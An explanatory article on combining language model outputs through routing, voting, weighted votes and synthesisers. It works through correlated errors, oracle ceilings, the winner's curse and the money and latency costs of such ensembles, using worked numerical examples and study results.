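# Combining several language models or prompts: what it adds in accuracy and robustness, and what it costs in money and time

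## What can be combined, and what should the result be compared with?

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and predicts what comes next; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. An ensemble of language models combines several model outputs into one. The outputs may come from different models or from one model that answers several times, and each source of output is called a member of the ensemble. Machine learning researchers have long combined many imperfect classifiers into a better one. Language models that differ in training data, size and design might be expected to make different mistakes, so combining them could help too. How much it helps depends a good deal on what the ensemble is compared with.

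### Why one model gives different answers

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt (the question and any instructions), it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For example, the answer to "How many days after 28 February 2028 is 2 March 2028?" is 3, because 2028 is a leap year, but a model that misses the extra day will answer 2. Suppose that when the model reaches the number, it gives "3" a probability of 0.6, "2" a probability of 0.3 and "4" a probability of 0.1. It will then answer wrongly four times in ten on average.

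*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called temperature controls this draw. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt always gives the same text.

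In practice, a model at temperature zero often does not give the same answer every time. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differ because the server processes many users' requests in batches of varying size. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), such disturbances hardly matter for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but matter a lot between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model was undecided anyway.

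### Where variety comes from and where it is combined

The cheapest way to get variety is repeated sampling, which means putting the date question to one model five times and collecting five answers. A prompt ensemble also uses one model but rewords the task, for instance by asking it to list the dates one by one before counting. A multi-model ensemble puts the question to different models. Repeated sampling draws from the same probabilities each time, so if the model gives "2" a probability of 0.9, most of the extra answers will also be 2. Rewording the task can change those probabilities. A different model has been trained differently and may handle leap years better.

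*Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods by whether the combination happens before, during or after inference (running a model to produce an answer). An earlier survey, *Merge, Ensemble, and Cooperate!* (2024), used the same division.

A router picks one model before inference. For example, it might send the date question to a model with a good record on calendar arithmetic. Routers learn from records of which model answered which question correctly, or from pairs of answers with the better one marked, and many also weigh price and waiting time. Since only one model answers, routing is an ensemble only in the survey's wide sense, and is perhaps better thought of as an alternative to ensembling a pool of models.

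Models combined during inference generate one answer together. Suppose one model gives "2" a probability of 0.55 and "3" 0.45, while another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The averages are 0.375 and 0.625, so the system outputs "3", feeds it back to both models and moves on to the next token. Different models split text into different tokens, so most such methods must first match up the vocabularies. Coarser methods choose among fragments of a few words or whole reasoning steps.

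Methods that combine answers after inference work with complete answers. If five members answer 3, 3, 2, 4 and 5, a plurality vote returns 3, the most common answer, while a majority vote returns nothing, because no answer has more than half. Voting over repeated samples from one model is called self-consistency. Longer answers rarely match word for word, so some methods select the one most similar to the rest. Others use a judge, a language model that scores or ranks the candidates, or a synthesiser, a model that reads them all and writes a new answer, such as "Three days, because 2028 is a leap year." Chen and colleagues also include cascades among the methods that combine answers after inference. A cascade asks a cheap model first and calls a stronger one only if the first answer looks unreliable, for example because two samples gave 3 and 2.

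Model merging is a related technique that blends the parameters of several models into a single new one, leaving only one model to run and no outputs to combine.

### Cost, latency and robustness

Cost here mainly means money. Providers usually charge for the tokens a model reads and writes, so using five members means paying for five readings of the question and five answers, plus the fee for any judge or synthesiser. Latency is the time from sending a query to receiving the answer. If the members run in parallel, the user waits for the slowest one, but if they run one after another, the user waits for all of them. Tail latency, the delay on the slowest few per cent of queries, matters especially when a system waits for every member.

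Robustness means little unless we say what the system is robust against. It may need to handle harmless rephrasings of the date question, or a change in the data, such as a move from dates in English to dates in another language or calendar. It may need to withstand attackers who plant text to mislead a model or tune an output to please a judge. It may also need to keep working when a provider goes offline or, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, silently puts a new version behind the same model name. An ensemble can be robust to one of these problems but not another. For example, putting five rewordings to one model may guard against an unlucky phrase, but all five fail if the provider goes offline.

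### Four comparisons

In an invented example, three models, A, B and C, answer 100 questions. A gets 90 right, B 70 and C 68. All three are right on 50 questions. Only A and B are right on 14, only A and C on 12, and only B and C on 4. Only A is right on 14, only B on 2 and only C on 2. None is right on the last 2. A majority vote needs at least two correct models, so it scores 50 + 14 + 12 + 4 = 80.

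The vote beats the average member, which scores 76, by 4 percentage points. Some studies report their gains this way. Kostina (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, combined the value rankings that several models produced for ethnographic research and found a gain of 8 to 10 points on two measures over the models' individual average. This comparison is fair for someone who has no way of knowing which model is best and would otherwise pick one at random. Someone with a few hundred marked questions can choose better than that by testing the models on them first.

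The same vote scores 10 points lower than A, the best single model. It corrects A's answer on 4 questions but gets wrong the 14 that only A answered correctly.

A stricter comparison gives the best single model, A, the same budget as the vote, which used three calls. Suppose A is also called three times, and a vote among its answers scores 91. Real mixed pools can also show little advantage over repeated calls to one model. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Teng-Ruei Chen (2026) ran three models on 500 competition mathematics problems. Asking the smallest model three times gave practically the same chance of at least one correct answer as asking all three models once. *PACE* (2026) cites several studies in which multi-agent debate, where models respond to one another's answers, lost its advantage once simpler methods had an equal budget.

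Equal budgets are hard to arrange because calls differ in length and price, and the tokens a model uses for hidden reasoning are hard to count. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found the counts from one provider's interface unreliable, so it matched the number of tokens requested rather than the number used. In one of its tests, a request for 10,000 tokens led to only about 1,270 by the model's own count. Systems with the "same budget" in such a study have the same token allowance but may cost different amounts to run.

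The fourth comparison is with the oracle, an imagined selector that is right whenever at least one member is right. In the invented example it scores 98, which is 8 points more than A, and this difference is called the oracle gain. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) calls the oracle's score the ensemble's theoretical maximum. *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration* (2025), which defines its oracle by prediction error instead of right answers, stresses that this oracle does not correspond to any system that could be run. An oracle score can overstate what the members know. For example, a model that always says yes and a model that always says no together have an oracle score of 100% on yes-or-no questions.

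Another difficulty, described by Chen (2026) in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, is that a router must choose a model before it sees an answer, whereas the oracle chooses afterwards and so benefits from several tries. Suppose one model gets the date question right 60% of the time and another 50%. A router can do no better than 60%. Calling both models and keeping any correct answer succeeds 80% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) if their errors are independent. The extra 20 points come from the second call, so a router that makes only one call cannot gain them. In the mathematics experiment, always calling the best overall model solved 96.1% of problems. Knowing the best model for each problem would have added an estimated 1.27 points, and keeping any correct answer another 0.59.

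The oracle gain also depends on how long the models' answers may be. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), the gain for four models on school mathematics problems was 16.9 points with about 256 tokens per answer and 3.5 points with 4,096.

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), a medical study, gives figures for every comparison except the equal-budget one. It tested twelve models on 3,076 multiple-choice questions and took a majority vote, which scored 88.0%. The reported accuracies imply that the average member scored about 81.6%. The best single model scored 88.3%, and its difference from the vote could easily be due to chance. All twelve models missed 107 questions, so the oracle score is 96.5%.

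| The vote compared with | Invented example (vote: 80) | Vote's lead | Twelve medical models (vote: 88.0) | Vote's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | 76 | +4 | 81.6 | +6.4 |
| Best single model | 90 | −10 | 88.3 | −0.3 |
| Best single model, same budget | 91 | −11 | not measured | – |
| Oracle | 98 | −18 | 96.5 | −8.5 |

The medical result can be truthfully reported as a gain of more than six points or as no gain, depending on the baseline. Polling all twelve models also cost 10.2 times as much as using the best one alone. The oracle figure is less reliable than it looks, because when Nananukul and Kejriwal had a newer model audit the 107 questions that every model got wrong, it flagged the official answer as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of them.

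### Choosing the winner on the test itself

Someone has to choose "the best single model" by comparing scores on a set of questions. If the same questions supply its final score, that score comes out too high, which statisticians call the winner's curse. For example, suppose ten models would each get 80% right in the long run. On a test of 500 questions, luck alone typically moves a score by about 1.8 points either way. If their luck is independent, the highest of the ten scores will be nearly 83% on average.

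*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the top scores on public leaderboards are off. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks and 173 leaderboard entries, it estimates that the leaders' score of 79.2% is about 0.9 points too high. The paper also ranks models on one half of the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks and rescores them on the other half. The top model's score was off by 2.38 points on average. The error on a full leaderboard should be smaller, because half a test gives noisier scores, but it could still matter because many ensemble studies report gains of only one or two points.

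Picking the best single model on the test questions makes an ensemble look worse than it is, and picking the best committee the same way makes it look better. There are usually far more committees than single models to pick from, and twelve models already form 495 committees of four. Nananukul and Kejriwal tried all of them, and committees of every other size. The best committee of four reached 89.4%, which was 1.1 points above the best single model. They say that they chose it with hindsight and that no usable selection method could beat it. The 1.1 points are therefore the most that choosing a committee could have gained on those questions, and anyone choosing in advance should expect less.

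Choosing the better option for each problem after seeing the results can show a gain that is only chance. *Resample or Reroute?* (2026) studied programming problems where a system could either ask the same model again or switch to another. Picking the better action for each problem in hindsight looked 2.7 points better than always taking the same action. But when the analysis randomly shuffled which result belonged to which action, the same calculation gave an average gain of about 3.2 points, so the apparent benefit was no larger than chance would produce.

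The remedy is to choose each ensemble's best member on one set of questions and score it on another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does this across ten benchmarks, using half of the questions for each step. In the ensembles that the study selected for diversity, the average member answered 65.5% of questions correctly, a plurality vote 78.1%, and the best member, chosen this way, 84.7%. A majority vote scored 72.4%, almost six percentage points below the plurality vote, because it counts a question without a majority as a failure.

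## Why can a vote beat its members, and when do shared errors stop it?

Voting works because correct members can outvote those that make a mistake. If one model misses the leap year in the date question, its error doesn't change the result as long as most of the others account for it. The benefit depends on how accurate the members are and how often they get the same questions wrong.

### Independent voters

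The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the basic case in 1785. In his case, a question has two possible answers, every voter is right with the same probability p, and the voters' mistakes are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong tells us nothing about the others. If p is above one half, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the number of voters grows, and its accuracy approaches 100% (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). The number of voters is kept odd to avoid ties.

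If three voters are each independently right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five voters, it is right 94.2% of the time.

When voters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, going from three voters to five raises the accuracy of a majority vote from 89.6% to 94.2%. The two extra voters can change the result only when the first three split two to one. They overturn a correct majority if both are wrong, which happens on 0.384 × 0.2² = 1.5% of questions, and an incorrect majority if both are right, which happens on 0.096 × 0.8² = 6.1%. The difference accounts for the 4.6-point gain. Adding voters lowers accuracy when each is usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, three voters reach 35.2% and five reach 31.7%.

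With more than two possible answers, a plurality vote can be right even when its members are usually wrong, because the correct answer only has to be more likely than each wrong one. If every member picks the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, a large enough vote will almost always be right. But if members pick one tempting wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one still 40%, a large vote will almost always choose the wrong answer.

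### Unequal voters

Suppose instead that voter A is right 90% of the time, and B and C 70% each. A majority vote is right on 86.8% of questions:

- all three are right on 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 44.1%
- A and just one of the others are right on 0.9 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 37.8%
- B and C are right without A on 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 4.9%

A alone would have scored 90%. B and C correct A's mistakes on 4.9% of questions, but they outvote its right answers on 8.1% (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3). For the vote to beat A, they would each need to be right more than 75% of the time. At 80% each, the vote would score 92.8%.

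Giving A more weight fixes this. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) describes the best weights, which it credits to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). Each voter's weight is its log-odds of being correct, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its accuracy. No other rule makes fewer errors if the voters are independent, their true accuracies are known and the two answers are equally likely beforehand.

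Voter A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 70% of the time. When A votes yes and B and C vote no, yes is more likely to be correct. The probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081 if yes is correct, and 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049 if no is correct. Each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by p/(1 − p), where p is the voter's accuracy. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, in which A has a weight of 2.20 and B and C have 0.85 each, or 1.69 together. A therefore decides every question, and the weighted vote is exactly as accurate as A alone.

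Adding two more voters with 70% accuracy would change that. The four weaker voters would have a combined weight of 3.39, enough to overrule A only when all four agree. The weighted vote would then reach 91.7%, while an equal vote among the five would get 89.0%, still below A alone.

The best weight also depends on the number of possible answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows that with K options it is log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)), again for independent voters. On a question with four options, A's weight is 3.30 and B and C have 1.95 each, so together B and C can overrule A. When two independent voters are both wrong, they pick the same wrong option only a third of the time, so their agreement is better evidence than it was on a yes-or-no question. The weighted vote scores 92.2%. Ai and colleagues prove that a vote weighted this way beats every member unless one member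 weighs at least as much as all the others combined, and that equal weights are best when members are equally accurate, as when one model answers several times.

In practice, the accuracies are estimates from a test. A model that gets 20 out of 20 right has an estimated log-odds of infinity and would outvote all the others combined. For small tests, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This gives A 0.4 and B and C 0.2 each, so B and C together can tie with A but not beat it. This weight cannot take full advantage of one very good member. With larger tests, the estimated log-odds become safe to use.

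*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that if errors were independent, the best committee of any given size would contain the most accurate models. A weaker but different model can therefore be the better choice only when errors are correlated.

### Shared causes of error

Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts and methods. Two language models may have learned from the same mistaken web page, and if a question is badly worded, every member of an ensemble receives it.

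In an invented pool of models, each model has a 90% chance of being right on seven-eighths of the questions and a 10% chance on the remaining eighth, which are misleading. Each model is therefore right 80% of the time overall, like Condorcet's voters above, and on any particular question the models err independently. Yet a vote of three models scores 85.4%, compared with 89.6% for three of Condorcet's voters, and a vote of five scores 86.9%, compared with 94.2%. Adding more models cannot raise the score above 87.5%, because a large vote gets all the ordinary questions right and all the misleading ones wrong.

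Repeated sampling has the same limit. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to return that answer.

### What a correlated panel is worth

The error correlation, ρ, measures how much more often two members fail together than they would by chance. In the invented pool, two models are both wrong on 11% of questions. Independent models with the same 20% error rate would both be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Dividing the difference by 0.2 × 0.8 gives ρ = 0.07/0.16, or about 0.44. A value of 0 means the two members' errors are uncorrelated, and a value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions.

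The effect on an ensemble is simplest to calculate when the members give numbers and the system averages them. Suppose n models mark an essay. Each model's error has variance σ² (the average squared deviation), and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum contains n terms of σ², one per model, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. An average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the total divided by n²:

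σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding models shrinks the term with n in it but doesn't change ρσ². If one model's marks are typically off by 10 points and ρ is 0.4, the average of three is typically off by 7.7 points and the average of ten by 6.8, and no number of models brings it below 6.3. If the models' errors were independent, the average of just three would typically be off by 5.8. Josef Chen (2026) notes in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that investors have long used the same formula, since buying shares in more companies does not remove the risk that the whole market falls.

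The formula also converts a correlated panel into an equivalent number of independent votes. The average of m independent members has variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance for k correlated members gives

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this formula to nine models acting as judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The result is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five such judges would already give 1.95. As k grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ, or 2.56 here, so a hundred judges with this correlation would still count for less than three independent ones.

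Effective votes describe how much an average fluctuates, and they do not translate directly into the accuracy of a majority vote. For that we need a model of how the errors arise. Turkmen and colleagues suppose that each member has a hidden score on each question, made up of a component that all members share and some noise of its own, and that the member is wrong when its score falls below a threshold. If each member has accuracy α and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited panel falls only to

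Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With members that are 80% accurate, the panel's accuracy stops at 97.0% if ρ is 0.2 and at 88.3% if ρ is 0.5. A cleverer voting rule would not help, because the result holds for the best possible way of combining the answers.

### The ceiling on choosing among answers

A simpler limit needs no model of the errors at all. Let β be the all-wrong rate, the share of questions on which every member is wrong. A router, a vote or a cascade always returns an answer that some member gave. On those questions every available answer is wrong, so the accuracy of any such method is at most 1 − β. The oracle reaches this ceiling by definition. Subtracting the best single model's accuracy gives

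oracle gain = (best model's error rate) − β

In the previous section's 100-question example, the best model missed 10 questions and all three models missed 2, so combining them could gain at most 8 points. A small β means a high ceiling on accuracy, and Chen warns against reading it as a sign that combining models is pointless. There is little to gain when β is close to the best model's error rate, because the other models then fail on nearly everything the best one gets wrong.

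Chen also uses the ceiling in an inexpensive test that can be run before building anything. All the candidate models answer a few hundred marked questions, and the tester counts the questions that every model misses. If they all miss 10 out of 200, we can be 95% confident that β is at least about 2.7%. If the best model's accuracy is 92%, no router, vote or cascade over that pool can then add more than about 5.3 points, and gaining that much would require choosing a correct answer every time at least one model gives one.

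Real methods fall short of the ceiling because they must also pick the right answer from those generated. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) drew 16 answers per question from each of three models. The most common answer was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the 16 included a correct answer only 43% of the time, so even a perfect selector would fix less than half of the vote's errors.

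A method that produces a new answer can get past the ceiling. If two models estimate a length of 100 metres as 90 and 110, both are wrong but their average is right. A synthesiser can similarly combine correct steps from different flawed solutions. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, built an artificial task where the answer was the sum of two values, each of which appeared in a different wrong candidate. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, got 76.7% of these right when it read the candidates and none when it did not.

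Results on ordinary problems were less encouraging. Farmanfarmaian gave the same model sets of four candidate solutions to competition mathematics problems. When all four were wrong, the model still reached the right answer 15.5% of the time, but it was right 27.7% of the time when it solved the same problems without seeing any candidates. Reading wrong solutions lowered its accuracy, so the 15.5% is not good evidence of successful recombination. With the candidates, it also wrote about 1,700 tokens on average, compared with 8,300 without them, and most of its wrong answers repeated a candidate's answer.

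The synthesiser did better when at least one candidate was correct. With exactly one correct candidate, it scored 67.2%, while a plurality vote scored 15.6%. With two or more, it scored 88.7% and the vote 96.0%, a difference that could be chance. These figures come from one small model and 60 problems, and a stronger synthesiser might behave differently. Still, a synthesiser that beats the ceiling may do so only because it gets another attempt at the question, so a fair test has to include a fresh attempt without the candidates.

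### Why pairwise correlation cannot give the ceiling

Studies of ensembles often report the average correlation between pairs of members. For two members, this is enough to find β. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, they are both wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to explain why pairing different kinds of models can help less than expected. If two models each err on 20% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of questions. Replacing one with a less similar model that lowers the correlation to 0.26, but errs on 25% of questions, only reduces the share both get wrong to 9.5%.

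The study found a similar result when 15 open models judged whether claims were true. Classifiers inferred each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

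With three or more members, pairwise correlation no longer determines β, even when we also know every member's accuracy. Chen proves this with three members that are each wrong half the time. Any two of them err independently, so every pairwise correlation is zero. The total number of errors on a question could still be always even, always odd, or sometimes even and sometimes odd, and β differs between these cases.

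| Number of errors | Equally likely patterns | All-wrong rate β | Majority vote | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always even | nobody wrong; A and B; A and C; B and C | 0 | 25% | 100% |
| Even or odd | all eight combinations | 1/8 | 50% | 87.5% |
| Always odd | only A wrong; only B; only C; all three | 1/4 | 75% | 75% |

In every row, each member is wrong in half of the patterns and each pair is wrong together in a quarter of them, as independence requires. Yet β ranges from 0 to 1/4, and the vote becomes less accurate as the oracle becomes more accurate. When the number of errors is always even, some member always has the right answer, but any errors come in pairs, so the two wrong members outvote the right one.

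Real models are unlikely to follow a parity rule. A more realistic possibility is what Chen calls a common shock. A fraction π of questions defeat every model, and on the rest each model errs independently with probability α₀. With m models,

β = π + (1 − π)α₀ᵐ

As the pool grows, the second term vanishes and β settles at π. More models of the same kind cannot lower it any further.

The common shock can have the same accuracy and pairwise correlation as the earlier pool with misleading questions. If 9.9% of questions defeat everyone and each model errs on 11.25% of the others, every model is again right 80% of the time and ρ is again 0.44. The two pools still behave differently:

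| | Independent errors | Misleading questions | Common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Vote of three | 89.6% | 85.4% | 87.0% |
| Vote of five | 94.2% | 86.9% | 89.1% |
| Vote of very many | 100% | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| All-wrong rate, five models | 0.03% | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| All-wrong rate, very many models | 0% | 0% | 9.9% |

In a large pool with misleading questions, some model almost always has the right answer, so a good way to select it could be very valuable. In a large pool with a common shock, even a perfect selector would do no better than the vote. A buyer can distinguish the two cases by counting the questions that every model misses, but not by measuring the pairwise correlation, which is 0.44 in both.

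Real data show signs of common shocks. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in a hard multiple-choice test, that all 37 of its models got wrong. Chen found that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. A statistical model with one shared factor, fitted to their pairwise correlations, predicted 2.1%. Some of these failures may come from faulty answer keys, like those suspected in the medical study described earlier, which would look the same as a common shock.

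### How alike are real models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors. It used three datasets covering more than 350 models: 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, 71 models answering 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and 20 models rating 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

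Two accurate models will often agree because both are right. To exclude this kind of agreement, Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models missed and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance.

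Models from different companies can give the same wrong answers. Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Some of the other closest pairs are less surprising, such as two Llama models, one of which is based on the other.

In a regression, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher on Hugging Face and 2.2 points higher on HELM when two models came from the same company. Sharing a base architecture was associated with 7.6 points more agreement on Hugging Face, the only data set with this information. Even after allowing for these features, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate agreed about 5 points more on Hugging Face and 13.5 points more on HELM than two models of average accuracy. For the résumés,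 the study compared how far each model's ratings departed from human ones. More accurate models again had more similar errors, but the effect of a shared company was too small to distinguish from chance.

Choosing members is harder because the most accurate models also tend to make the same mistakes. The reason is less clear. More accurate models may be converging, perhaps because they learn from similar data. The questions they still get wrong may also be harder ones, where one wrong option is especially tempting. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct and better models may choose those more often.

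The models in the study are also old. Chen measured how correlated errors were among 15 models available in 2026 and found that coming from the same company had a similar but modest effect. On a mixture of subjects, the average correlation was 0.53 for models from the same company and 0.46 for models from different companies. On a harder test, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. Most of the correlation therefore remained when the models came from different companies.

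Agreement on wrong answers differs from both ρ and β because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. It matters a lot in a plurality vote, since wrong answers often win when they match but rarely when they are scattered. In the earlier example with four options, adding B and C improved on A because they chose the same wrong answer only a third of the time when both were wrong. If they did so 60% of the time, as the average pair on HELM did, they would wrongly overrule A on 4.9% of questions instead of 2.7%. They would still correct A on 4.9%, so the gain of 2.2 points would disappear, even if B and C were no more likely than before to be wrong together.

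## What does an ensemble cost in money, time and training?

Providers charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher one, often five or six times as much, for the tokens it writes. If a prompt has I tokens, the answer has O tokens and the prices per token are a and b, one call costs

aI + bO

Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer 500, at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The prompt costs $0.0025 and the answer $0.0075, so the call costs $0.010. Three separate calls cost $0.030. If the provider bills for the prompt only once and generates three answers from it, the total is $0.025.

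A synthesiser needs a fourth call. Its input, the question and all three answers, is 2,500 tokens and its output is 500 tokens, so the call costs $0.01375. This brings the ensemble's total to about $0.044, more than four times the cost of a single call. A judge that takes the same input but only picks the best answer would add about $0.006 instead. With a synthesiser, each further member adds $0.010 for its own call and $0.00125 for the extra synthesiser input, so the total cost rises linearly with the number of members.

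Costs vary a lot between models in a mixed pool. In the medical study described earlier, Nananukul and Kejriwal paid $60.60 to put 3,076 questions to twelve models. MedGemma 27B accounted for $20.03 of that, and Llama 3.1 8B for $0.16. Size was a poor guide to cost. The small Qwen 3.5 9B used 17.6 million tokens, more than twice as many as any other model, and cost over three times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is much larger and was more accurate.

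### Caching, batches and hidden reasoning

With prompt caching, a provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins with exactly the same text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists 1.25 times the normal input rate for storing text for five minutes, and 2.5% to 10% of the normal rate for reading it back, depending on the model. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, has the same surcharge for storing text and charges 5% of the normal rate for reading it back with GPT-6.2.

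If cached reads are billed at 5% of the input price, caching would lower the cost of the three separate calls only from $0.030 to $0.026, because most of the cost is output. The 1,000-token prompt would also be just under OpenAI's 1,024-token minimum for caching, although Anthropic's newest models accept 512. Caching saves much more when the members share a long document. With a 20,000-token prompt, one call costs $0.0575 and three cost $0.1725 without caching. Caching lowers the cost of the three calls to $0.090, about 1.6 times that of a single uncached call.

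That saving depends on timing, because according to Anthropic a stored prompt becomes available only after the first response has started, so none of three calls sent at the same moment can use it. If each pays the surcharge for storing the document, the three cost $0.21, more than they would without caching. Sending one call and waiting for its first words before sending the others avoids this. In a prompt ensemble, the document should come before the reworded instructions, because any change near the start of the prompt makes everything after it count as new. A multi-model ensemble saves less, because each model has to process the document separately.

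Users who can wait pay less. Anthropic has charged half the standard rate for batches of requests, and the caching rates apply on top of that, according to its price documentation. OpenAI takes 30% off for some background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40% off for an eight-hour window. A single model gets the same discounts, so the ensemble with a synthesiser still costs 4.4 times as much. The synthesiser also cannot start until the members finish, so the ensemble needs two rounds, which could take 16 hours with the eight-hour window.

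Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that users pay for the reasoning tokens but cannot see them through the programming interface. OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, charges for them as output. If each call in the example used 3,000 reasoning tokens as well as its 500-token answer, it would cost $0.055 instead of $0.010, and three members and a synthesiser would cost about $0.22. The user would pay for all three members' reasoning, but the synthesiser would normally read only their short answers.

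The money spent on an ensemble could instead pay for reasoning. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested Kimi K2.5 with and without reasoning on 1,273 questions. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 85.0% to 94.5% and its cost per thousand questions from $0.13 to $6.71, so one answer with reasoning cost as much as 51 without it.

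### Waiting for the slowest member

If three members take 2, 3 and 6 seconds, the user waits 6 seconds when the members run in parallel and 11 when they run one after another. A synthesiser that takes 3 seconds raises these waits to 9 and 14 seconds.

An ensemble that waits for every member is delayed more often than a single model, because one slow call holds up the whole answer. Suppose 5% of calls are slow, independently of one another. With three members, at least one call is slow 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³), and with nine members, 37% of the time. Delays are less frequent if slow calls tend to coincide because of a shared cause, such as a busy server. If they always coincided, the ensemble would be slow only 5% of the time.

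Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2025), in *Balancing Information Accuracy and Response Timeliness in Networked LLMs*, give a formula for the average delay. Each member needs a fixed time t plus a random wait, which is independent of the others and follows an exponential distribution with mean w. With m calls running, the first finishes after w/m on average. The next takes another w/(m − 1), and so on until the last, which takes another w. The average delay is therefore

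t + w(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

If t is 2 seconds and w is 1 second, one member takes 3.0 seconds on average, three take 3.8 and nine take 4.8. The average time grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of members, m, so under these assumptions enlarging the panel increases the expense far more than the running time.

Real delays are often less regular. Freyer and colleagues timed their calls in October 2026. The first four models in the table used a low reasoning setting.

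| Model | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Median delay | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95.1% | $1.40 | 1.6 s | 3.9 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.9% | $0.86 | 2.5 s | 5.3 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.8% | $0.88 | 3.2 s | 5.9 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 95.5% | $0.19 | 3.0 s | 33.8 s |
| GLM-5 | 95.0% | $7.25 | 9.5 s | 231.9 s |
| Kimi K2.5 with reasoning | 94.5% | $6.71 | 44.3 s | 508.6 s |

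DeepSeek V4.1 Flash looks like a good addition to a panel of the first three, since it is accurate, cheap and usually quick. But a panel that waits for its answer will take at least 34 seconds on one question in twenty. The models ran through different providers, on different dates and with different numbers of simultaneous requests, so the delays depend on the hosting as well as the model.

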